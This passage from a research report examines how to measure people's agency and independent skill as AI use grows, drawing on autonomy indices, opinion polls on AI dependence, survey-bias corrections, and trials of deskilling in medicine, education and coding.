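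Weak correlations could mean that the index measures something new or that it is noisy. Its correlation with people's satisfaction with their decisions, which averaged 0.38 for men and 0.32 for women, is better evidence that it measures something real. But satisfaction is also self-reported, so the same bias could affect both answers.

The Chad study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,365 men and 6,232 women aged 15 or over in 2012. Here the answers separated into only two groups, controlled and autonomous, so Vaz and colleagues built a simpler index with weights of −3 and +3. It ranked people almost exactly as the original did. Women scored lower than men on average in every domain that both sexes were asked about, except making large household purchases. The abstract reports this gap in all eight domains, but only women answered about feeding infants. Education again had no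 link with women's autonomy, but more educated men scored higher in several domains, so the Bangladesh result holds only partly in Chad.

Both studies had trouble with questions about rewards. The Bangladesh survey combined avoiding punishment and gaining a reward in one question about external motivation. In Chad, answers about getting "a reward or a benefit" often correlated with answers about autonomous motives, and the researchers dropped that item from several domains. The problem would be worse in an AI survey, because many people use AI to save time, and the original wording would count that benefit against their autonomy at double weight. Questions about pressure to use AI have to be separate from questions about what people gain from it.

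Researchers are still adapting the index. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta (2026), in *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy*, reworked it for urban middle-class women in Delhi, who have more economic resources than most populations in the earlier studies.

### Possible baselines

The World Values Survey has put a common questionnaire to national samples in more than 90 countries since 1981, according to the European University Institute's *World Values Survey* guide. One question asks how much freedom of choice and control people feel they have over the way their lives turn out, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). In the first wave, about 62% of respondents chose 7 or higher, based on figures in VoxDash's *How much freedom of choice and control*. The eighth wave started in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey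 (WVS)*, so the series covers the years before and after chatbots became common.

The general question is too broad to detect small changes. "The way your life turns out" covers health, family, work and luck, so AI would need a very large effect to move the average. In Chad, a general ladder question about agency did not correlate significantly with the Relative Autonomy Index in any domain, for men or women. A stable national average on the general question would therefore be weak evidence of whether people were acting under more pressure at work or when dealing with a benefits office.

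UNDP's *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* (2025) used the same question, then asked how much choice and control people expected to have in five years, as digital technologies including AI became more integrated into daily life. The gap between the two answers measures hope or worry, and it covers other digital technologies as well as AI. The forecasts could still become useful in 2030 if someone asks the same populations the original question and compares the answers. UNDP also asked whether people were exposed to AI more than they wanted, and whether they were confident they could control their interactions with it. These questions are closer to present conditions, and the one on unwanted exposure could detect AI that people did not choose.

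The 2025 Agency in America survey, by the Archbridge Institute, is narrower but has more detail by area of life. The Harris Poll questioned 2,009 American adults online from 11 to 15 September 2025. Respondents read that "agency is the ability to exercise control over one's own life" and then rated how much they agreed that they had it, overall and in seven areas. Nine in ten agreed that they had agency overall. Agreement by area ranged from 84% for finances to 92% for moral character. Adults under 30 reported less agency than older people.

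Because 90% already agree, the headline figure can't rise much, and a small fall could be within the 2.5-point margin of error. Tracking how strongly people agree would detect smaller changes. The survey also came almost three years after ChatGPT's release, so it can serve as a baseline only for later AI systems. More educated Americans reported more agency in every area, whereas education made little difference to index scores in rural Bangladesh. The populations are very different, but so are the things measured, since the Archbridge Institute asked about perceived agency and the index is about motives.

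### Adding AI to existing surveys

Several large surveys now ask about AI. Gallup's 2026 World Poll includes questions on AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Official household surveys on internet use in Austria, Brazil, South Korea and elsewhere have also added AI questions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, compared nine sets of questions in its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence through household surveys* (2025). It recommends that countries prioritize awareness, use, frequency of use, the areas of life in which people use AI, and the specific activities they use it for. The list does not include agency, and only one of the nine sets, from the UN Development Programme, asks about choice and control over one's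 life.

Analysts who want to relate AI use to agency need data on both from the same people. The cheapest way to collect this would be to add the choice-and-control question to official surveys that already ask about AI, and AI-use questions to surveys that already track agency over time. New questions should come after the old ones, so that thinking about AI does not affect answers that must stay comparable with earlier years.

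Gallup's tests of draft questions about AI give some idea of how to word questions about agency. In late 2025, interviewers tried the drafts on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. An abstract definition of AI confused people, so the final version describes common uses and names tools familiar in each country. "Daily" use covered both people who used AI once a day and people who used it many times a day, and the two groups felt differently about it. Participants also resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried" because many were both, and some wanted to separate AI's effect on themselves from its effect on other people. These responses are a good reason not to ask in a single question whether AI gives people "more or less control".

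OPHI advises asking a factual question about a domain before asking about motives, so that respondents have something concrete in mind. Following that order, a set of questions on health might run:

1. In the past three months, have you had to decide what to do about a health problem?
2. Who made the decision: you, you and someone else together, or someone else?
3. How true is each of these reasons for what you did? You would have got into trouble otherwise. Other people would have thought badly of you. You thought it was the right thing to do.
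4. Did you ask a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini what to do?
5. If so, could you have done something different from what it suggested, had you wanted to?
6. Could you have reached a decision without it?

Everyone who has faced such a decision answers the first four questions, so the survey would collect the same evidence on motives from people who don't use AI. The last question records how independent people think they are, which may differ from what they could actually do. All six would need the kind of testing Gallup did, in each language.

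Questions like these work only when people know that AI is involved. For that reason, ITU advises that surveys ask about conscious use, and accepts that this limits what they can measure. A woman whose benefit claim was given low priority because of an automated score could truthfully answer that she had never used AI.

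## Whether people's answers about AI track their real agency

Pollsters have already asked many people how AI affects them. The answers look encouraging or alarming depending on the question, sometimes within a single poll.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,505 American adults that Elon University ran from 14 to 18 May 2026. Of these, 1,163 used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some published figures cover all the adults and others only the LLM users. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) reports 1,025 Americans' answers about how AI's overall influence had felt. Poonsiriwong's *State of AI & Human Flourishing* describes that survey as a pilot meant to relate different kinds of AI use to established measures of flourishing.

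UNDP surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, online in Germany and the United States and by telephone elsewhere. UNDP counts an answer of 8 to 10 on its ten-point scale as "high" control over one's life. It groups countries by its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines income, education and health.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
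|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Anderson | All US adults | Used an LLM in the past week | 65% |
| | All US adults | Whether other people will keep the ability to think critically | 55% not confident, 15% confident |
| | LLM users | Growing overly dependent on LLMs for answers | 39% |
| | LLM users | Have felt manipulated | 22% |
| | LLM users | AI's effect on their own critical thinking | 42% improved, 8% worsened |
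| MIT Media Lab | Americans | AI's overall influence on their life | 79% positive, about 4% negative |
| UNDP | People in very high HDI countries | High control over their life | 45% now, 32% expected in five years |
| | People in low and medium HDI countries | High control over their life | 45% now, 46% expected in five years |

If "users" means roughly the people who use an LLM every week, the 39% who feel overly dependent are about a quarter of all adults. Only 8% of users thought their critical thinking had got worse, so at least 31% of users felt overly dependent without thinking this. They may be right, for instance if they rely on AI for recipes but question its answers about work, or they may be judging themselves too kindly.

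The changes between the two polls are harder to interpret than the levels. Rainie and Anderson compare the 65% who had used an LLM in the past week with 52% in early 2025, but the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), the Elon group behind both polls, asked in the earlier one whether people *ever* used an LLM. Past-week use is a stricter test, so the real growth was probably larger than 13 points. The share of users who felt too dependent rose from 33% to 39%, while the share who had felt manipulated barely changed from 21%. The 2025 poll had only 500 users, and many people took up LLMs between the two polls, so the rise in felt dependence could reflect sampling error or a change in who uses LLMs.

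### Why the polls seem to disagree

The 42% who say AI has improved their thinking were asked about themselves and the present, while the 55% who have doubts about other people's thinking were asked about others and the future. Other surveys help separate the effects of these two differences.

People are gloomier about AI's effects on others than on themselves, even when asked about the same time frame. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 30-country Ipsos survey about how AI would affect people's own jobs and the job market over the next five years. North Americans and Europeans were more hopeful about their own jobs than about the job market. Answers about creativity differ in a similar way. In Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026), more adults thought chatbots helped their creativity than thought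 they hurt it. But in Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), majorities took a negative view of AI's effect on "our" ability to think creatively. People tend to think that media influence others more than themselves, and they may be doing the same with AI. Both answers could also be accurate, since individual gains need not add up to a collective gain.

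UNDP asked the same people about their control now and in five years. In very high HDI countries, the share expecting high control in five years is 13 points lower than the share reporting it now, and older people expect to lose more than younger ones. UNDP's *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a set of staff answers to questions from a webinar, offers one possible reading. People in these countries may have seen more automation and heard more debate about privacy and jobs, while people in poorer countries may see AI as a way to reach services they lack.

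Ageing may also explain part of the fall in how much control people expect to have. A 75-year-old may expect less control in five years because of her health, whatever happens with AI, and richer countries have older populations. The question about the future changes both the time frame and the mention of AI, so it can't separate their effects. Asking half the sample about the next five years without mentioning technology would show how much of the fall has to do with AI.

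People can also be satisfied with AI's influence without being in control. The people in MIT's survey rated that influence, and someone can welcome it even when a system makes her choices for her. Responses are much less favorable to a question closer to autonomy. In Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI would feel* (2026), a poll of 1,000 Americans, 22% agreed that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI would still feel like their own, and 45% disagreed.

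### What heavy users mean by feeling capable

The interviews by Beacock and colleagues give some idea of what lies behind the positive ratings. They sorted the gains that 51 daily chatbot users described into five dimensions of perceived agency:

- Instrumental: getting particular tasks done, such as translating a document.
- Cognitive: thinking clearly and forming opinions.
- Affective: understanding and managing one's emotions.
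- Relational: building and handling relationships with other people.
- Structural: finding one's way through institutions, or changing them.

Most participants reported gains in more than one dimension. A person who writes emails faster can give the same answer about AI's overall influence as one who has learned to deal with a hospital.

These perceived gains affected whether people kept using AI more than errors did. A medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and realised only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. This did not make him more cautious, because he thought the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable". A Berlin lawyer kept using AI for translation although she found it hard to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Perceived agency will therefore probably stay high for some time after the quality of the help has dropped.

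The largest gains came from people in unstable circumstances. One American woman was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She treated a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired. A teacher in Singapore, who had plenty of friends and interests outside work, used AI for lesson plans and emails but not for personal matters. People with settled lives like his felt more efficient but seldom felt that AI had changed what they could become.

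AI may help most where people have the least support. But the woman also said that a close friend "used to be my ChatGPT", so part of what she gained replaced something she had lost. This is a problem for a national indicator, because if a government closed its advice offices and people turned to chatbots instead, they might attribute more gains to AI.

Beacock and colleagues warn that AI could give people a short-term boost but leave their ability to act later no better, or even weaker, because they lose skills or keep handing over their judgement. Four of the paper's nine authors work for Google, three of them at its Jigsaw unit, and the other five are listed under Gemic, a consultancy. Google sells a chatbot, so it has an interest in the finding that people value chatbots despite their mistakes. The warning goes against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

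### Why sincere answers can mislead

People sometimes come to want only what they can get. Jon Elster compared such adapted preferences to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen pointed to a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but under 3% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum described a woman in Kerala who had carried bricks for years for less pay than the men and did not get upset, because she saw no way to change it.

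A loan officer could adapt in the same way. Suppose his bank gives an AI system the final say on small loans and leaves him to explain the results to customers. In the first year he rates his control over his work at 3 out of 10. Two years later he no longer wants to decide loans, and he rates his control at 7, though his authority hasn't changed. Elster distinguished preferences that people reshape on purpose from those that shift without their noticing, and either could explain the 7.

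Response shift changes what people's ratings mean, even if they want the same things as before. Suppose two women each rated their ability to write a letter of complaint at 7 in 2022, when they compared themselves with colleagues. By 2026, one compares herself with a chatbot and answers 5, while the other counts the chatbot as part of her ability and answers 9. Neither has become better or worse at writing alone. Their average is still 7, so the survey shows no change, even though both now use the scale differently. Health researchers sometimes address this by asking people to rate their past selves on today's scale. If the first woman now gives her 2022 self a 5, her ability has probably stayed the same, provided she remembers it correctly.

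Social desirability, the wish to give an answer that makes a good impression, is a simpler problem. The Berlin lawyer worried that people would take her AI use for laziness. Suppose that 30 of every 100 users depend heavily on AI but a third of them deny it, so a poll finds 20%. If dependence then becomes socially acceptable and all 30 admit it, the next poll finds 30%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. This could explain some of the rise in Elon's figure for dependence. People can also feel pressure to praise AI, for example when their employer is promoting it.

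*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) includes a standard check, a 13-item true-or-false test of social desirability given alongside a new questionnaire on how critically people use AI. Such tests list virtues few people can honestly claim, such as always being a good listener. If the people who claim many of them also score as unusually critical thinkers, the new questionnaire is partly measuring how they want to look. The interview method matters too, because people tend to describe themselves more favourably to an interviewer than on a web form. The two countries UNDP surveyed online are both in its very high HDI group, which makes that group's answers harder to compare with the others'.

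People in different countries can also understand the same question differently. Two farmers might have banks that use the same AI credit system and be equally free to borrow elsewhere. Asked about their "freedom of choice and control", one might think of the government, which leaves him alone, and answer 8. The other might think of his parents, who decide what he plants, and answer 5. Only the first has "high" control by UNDP's definition. In UNDP's results, about 57% of people in high HDI countries report high control now, compared with 45% in the richer, very high HDI group. The gap could reflect real differences in people's lives, but also differences in what they had in mind or how readily they give high numbers. The same explanations could apply to the findings in Ipsos' *AI in the Future* (2026), which contrasts confidence about AI in India and the Philippines with caution in France.

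### Tests and corrections

Researchers test a new questionnaire partly by comparing its scores with other measures. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with measures of related things, and discriminant validity if they do not simply duplicate a measure of something else. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a scale for *perceived* alignment, meaning how far an AI system seems to share the user's values. The researchers expected scores to rise with trust, to fall when people found a technology creepy, and to be fairly independent of a general liking for technology. They also compared cases that should clearly get different scores. One AI travel agent handled a request for a budget trip to London properly, while another, given the same request, chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

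An agency questionnaire needs a similar comparison, for example between workers who can overrule a system and workers in similar jobs who can't. Its scores also shouldn't depend too heavily on how fond people are of their chatbot. This is a concern because *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 (about 28% shared variation) between people's emotional bond with AI and how much they felt that AI helped them flourish. People may bond with systems that help them, or the bond may make the help seem greater. A survey that measured both felt benefits and attachment could at least show whether people who feel little attachment still report the benefits.

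Comparisons between countries require measurement invariance, which means that the questions work in the same way in each group. The usual test needs several questions about agency and assumes that each answer has this form:

answer = τ + (λ × agency) + error

In a simple model, a person's answer to a survey question equals τ + λ × agency, where τ is the starting level of the answer and λ is how strongly it responds to the person's agency. If λ is the same in two countries, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether agency rises with AI use. To compare averages, they also need τ to be the same. Suppose average agency is 5 and λ is 1 in both countries, but politeness raises τ from 0 to 1 in one of them. The average answers will be 5 and 6, so a league table will show a difference in agency that does not exist.

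Analysts can run the same test between survey years to look for response shift. The test needs more than one question, but most polls about AI and control, including UNDP's, rely on single questions. And if every answer shifts by the same amount, the shift appears in the model as a real change in agency. The test could still detect problems like the one in rural Bangladesh, where the Relative Autonomy Index fitted men's answers better than women's.

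Anchoring vignettes give researchers a common reference point for comparing people's self-ratings. People rate themselves and then fictional characters on the same scale. Gary King and colleagues made the method well known in 2004 with a survey about how much say people had in government. Respondents in China rated their own say higher than respondents in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. But the Chinese respondents also gave generous ratings to characters with very little say. When King and colleagues compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of the characters, Mexico ranked above China.

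In a survey about AI, the characters might be two people whose benefit claims an automated system has refused. No official will review Rosa's claim, but one will review Tomás's if he asks. The ratings below are invented.

| | Own control | Rosa's control | Tomás's control | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 6 | 2 | 5 | Above both characters |
| Respondent B | 7 | 7 | 9 | Level with Rosa |

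B gives herself the higher rating, but by her own standard she has no more control than someone who can't get a refusal reviewed. Her 7 for Rosa may also mean she has got used to decisions nobody will reconsider, so vignettes can reveal some lowered expectations that a plain rating would hide.

The method assumes that people judge themselves and the characters in the vignettes by the same standard, and that everyone understands the vignettes the same way. In 2011, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested these assumptions on older English people's reports of their physical and mental functioning, and rejected both in most of their tests. Vignettes are therefore better for testing whether a ranking is fragile than for producing a corrected one. They should describe what people can do about a decision and avoid product names, which would make them outdated within a year or two.

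All of these techniques rely on what people say, so some answers need to be compared with what people do. In the Elon poll, 66% of users said they check AI's accuracy against other sources, and 73% said they follow its recommendations at least sometimes. Both figures are self-reported, and people may remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't. Beacock and colleagues looked through recent chat histories with many participants. In each city, they also interviewed four participants together with a friend or relative, who might have noticed things the participant had not. A large survey could ask a few hundred respondents for permission to see their chat records, or test what they can do without AI. Analysts could then estimate how inaccurate the whole sample's answers are likely to be.

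### How far people's own judgement settles the matter

A serious objection to this checking is that agency includes having goals one endorses, and the person herself is usually in the best position to say whether she endorses them. Officials and experts have long told women and poor people that they did not know their own minds. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued that women who go along with restrictive customs are often making a bargain they understand well, given the options they have. The loan officer who stopped wanting to decide loans may also have made such a bargain.

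The objection is strong when the question is about values or pressure. If a woman says she is happy to let software choose her electricity tariff, or that she uses AI at work only because her manager insists, an outsider needs very good evidence to contradict her. Much the same applies to the 45% in Verasight's poll who doubted that a purpose they had worked out with AI would feel like their own, although they were imagining the situation and might feel differently after trying it.

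People's answers are much less reliable on matters of fact. A person can be wrong about whether she could do her job during an outage, whether an official would reconsider a refusal, or whether a chatbot has steered her. People are least likely to notice skilful manipulation, and some suspect manipulation where there was none, so the share of users a chatbot has actually manipulated could be higher or lower than the 22% who have felt manipulated. People also have no special insight into whether citizens in general still influence what their government does.

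Someone also has to decide which facts count. Nussbaum proposed a list of central capabilities that governments should secure whether or not people have learned to ask for them. Sen preferred to leave the list to public discussion. Sen's approach suits a new indicator better, because few people have yet had to consider which abilities they would mind losing to AI, and a list experts drew up today might protect the wrong ones. But a public that has already adapted to losing some abilities may leave them out because it no longer misses them.

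When a person's answer conflicts with the facts, a statistical office should publish both and not use one to correct the other. If a claimant says she has plenty of control over a benefits decision that no official will review, her answer is good evidence that she does not feel powerless. The statistical office should find out from the benefits office whether she could get the decision changed.

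## Testing what people can do without AI

The most direct way to find out whether someone could still do her job during an AI outage is to give her a task without AI. In the basic design, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, give both groups the same task, and repeat the test with new samples over several years. Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If people chose their own group, those who chose to work without AI would probably be the ones who were good at it.

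The test measures unassisted performance, assisted performance (with AI available) and the assistance gap, which is the assisted score minus the unassisted one. The gap by itself is a misleading measure of dependence. Suppose adults in two imaginary countries take a test on understanding tenancy agreements, and a score of 55 out of 100 is enough to avoid expensive mistakes. Between 2026 and 2030, the gap doubles in both countries.

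| | With AI | Without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, 2026 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Country A, 2030: the AI improved | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Country B, 2030: people got worse | 70 | 50 | 20 |

In country A people have lost nothing and can do more than before. In country B the average adult has dropped below 55 and would struggle in an outage. The gap would also double if people improved, say to 65 without AI and 85 with it. A statistical office should therefore publish both scores. People are independent if their unassisted score is high enough for the task, however large the gap is.

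Unassisted scores can fall for several reasons. Experts may lose a skill because they stop practising it, which researchers call deskilling. Beginners may never acquire it, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats as the more awkward problem for employers. Or people may have the skill but not try as hard. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one a study has found.

### Doctors who use AI every day

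The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors used it for only some examinations, so Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in the tumour-detection study that Bengio and colleagues cite, could compare the doctors' work without AI before and after the software arrived. The study covered 1,443 examinations without AI by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their career. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth.

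Something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%, but that should have raised detection, because men are more likely to have adenomas. More seriously, Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, so the doctors may mostly have missed the less dangerous ones. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

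A longer Norwegian trial found no lasting change. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

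| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unassisted rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in that group. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is within the margin of error.

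Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the measurements may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, using AI does worsen doctors' unassisted work, but the effect wears off after they stop. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since it did not improve their detection rate. An indicator should therefore record people's unassisted scores along with how much they use AI in the rest of their work and how recently they used it.

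### People learning something new

Most of the other trials test whether people acquire a skill at all. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, the trial involved about fifty classes in the ninth to eleventh grades and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised as usual, some had a chatbot that would supply answers, and some had a version that gave hints instead.

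*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which some students practiced with an ordinary chatbot, some practiced with a hint-giving tutor, and others were in a control group. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. On the exam, which everyone took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group. Tsipursky points out that a school judging the chatbot by practice work alone might have thought it had dramatically improved learning.

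Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among 52 software developers learning Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help during two coding tasks, and then everyone took a quiz without it. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so experience elsewhere did not prevent them from learning less. The result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools.

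Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens. Four people who had the AI write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions.

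Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who were allowed to use AI while learning did better when tested without it. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Proctors made sure that only half could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, the group that had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead. The gain lasted for students who had used AI to explain things and faded for those who had asked it to write for them.

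The instructions may account for much of the difference between these two trials. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, which rewards copying. Contractor and Reyes told students to study as they would for a college assignment, and both groups spent about the same time on it, so the AI group had little to gain by rushing. Only 9% of those who used AI relied on it mainly to do the work for them. Outside a laboratory, people can spend the time AI saves on something else, so Contractor and Reyes's trial is better evidence about how much people learn from an hour of study with AI than about how much they will learn once they have AI.

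Few trials have followed people for longer than about a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one that did (Barcaui, 2025). In that trial, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower than the others. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 adults practised responding with empathy while AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation, a very large effect. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

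AI can help people build skills or keep them from doing so, and the outcome seems to depend mostly on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Fan notes that no trial has randomised this directly, since researchers can assign people a chatbot but not a way of using it. Shen and Tamkin tested an assistant that waits for questions, and they expect people to learn even less from newer agents, which can do a whole task with little prompting.

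### People who stop trying

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examines effort as well as ability. In one experiment, American adults worked on fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

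The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. They fixed this in a second experiment by screening everyone with a test beforehand. Among 585 people, the differences were smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and skipping 10%, and the control group solving 77% and skipping 7%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant overall, though people who said they had mainly used AI to get answers skipped more than the control group.

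In both experiments, the extra skipping is about half the size of the shortfall in correct answers. Up to half of what looks like lower ability may therefore be people not trying, if they could have solved the problems they skipped. The effect appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes with AI, which is too short to forget how to do fractions. Some participants may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant. A national test that removed AI halfway through would have the same problem, so test-takers should know from the start which parts they will do without AI.

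### A ten-year record from an online maths platform

The closest thing to a population series comes from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require working with a plot on the screen. If students were using AI, their behaviour should have changed more on the word problems.

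After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth graders. On a placement test that some students take under supervision and others take alone, the odds of getting a word problem right, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% with supervision and rose by 85% without it. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60% of students used to solve a problem, these changes would lower that share to about 53% with supervision and raise it to about 74% without it.

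Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain both results. The rise among unsupervised students is hard to explain any other way, but the fall among supervised students has other possible causes. If students' reading had got worse since the pandemic, they would do worse on word problems than on graphs even if they had never used AI, and unsupervised students could hide the decline by asking a chatbot. The shorter study times make it likely that AI contributed, but the researchers could not see who used it, and the students whose study times they measured came from a different population than those who took the placement test. The estimate of the fall is also imprecise, since it is based on 6,698 answers and the data would fit a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%.

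Even so, the comparison between supervised and unsupervised students shows that a national indicator based on unsupervised online tests could have shown students getting much better at word problems while they were getting worse.

### From trials to whole populations

Fan concludes that no existing study justifies a claim about a whole population, in either direction. The trials cover students at one school or people who sign up for paid online tasks. A national figure needs a sample in which everyone has a known chance of being chosen, including people who never use AI.

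The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already runs two surveys that draw such samples. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) has tested 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science since 2000, usually every three years. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and the latest round covered about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies. The OECD keeps many questions from both surveys secret and reuses them so that scores from different years are comparable.

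Schools held almost all of the 2022 PISA tests before ChatGPT came out that November, and the adult survey's latest round took place in 2022 and 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. These results are probably the best baselines of unassisted skill that anyone will get. But the PISA students had just been through the pandemic school closures, so some recovery since then could hide a loss caused by AI. The adult survey's main weakness is that its rounds are about ten years apart. A smaller sample answering the same questions every two years would be much more useful.

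Neither survey measures how well people perform with a chatbot. The simplest way to add this would be to let an extra, randomly chosen group answer some of the questions with AI, but the larger sample would be expensive. To detect a change of *d* standard deviations in average scores between two rounds, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each round. Fan advises planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which are smaller than those in most trials. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per round, and somewhat more if researchers sample whole schools or neighbourhoods. Detecting an equally small change in the gap between scores with and without AI takes about 3,200 people in each of four groups (with and without AI in both rounds), or four times as many people overall. If money is short, measuring unassisted scores should come first.

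Refusals could hide a decline in what people can do without AI if heavy AI users are more likely to refuse the test. Suppose half the population uses AI heavily and would average 50 without it, while the other half uses it lightly and would average 70. The true average is 60, but if 80% of light users and only 40% of heavy users agree to take the test, the published average will be about 63. Interviewers should therefore ask about AI use before they mention the test, so that analysts can see who drops out and give more weight to the heavy users who stay. This weighting corrects the average only if the heavy users who refuse are about as skilled as those who take part.

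Low effort is a familiar problem in tests that don't count toward anything. In an experiment published in 2019, Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues offered students money for correct answers just before they took a test made up of PISA questions. The offer raised American students' scores but hardly changed those of students in Shanghai. A skills survey could offer a similar bonus to a random part of its sample in every round. If unassisted scores fall among people without the bonus but stay steady among those with it, people are trying less but have kept the skill.

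Keeping AI out of the test is the hardest part to do cheaply. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the developers in the no-AI group used AI anyway. Explicit warnings lowered this only to about 25% in the next pilot. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Unsupervised scores were suspect even before chatbots. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a comparison of 648 students in two online courses, where average exam scores were 10 to 20 points lower with webcam supervision than in earlier classes without it. Cheating is a bigger problem for an indicator than for a single exam, because it will tend to rise as more people use AI, pushing up the published trend. PISA takes place in supervised classrooms, and in the adult survey an interviewer sits with each person while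 they work on a tablet. Moving either to unsupervised web testing to save money would make its scores nearly useless as a measure of what people can do without AI.

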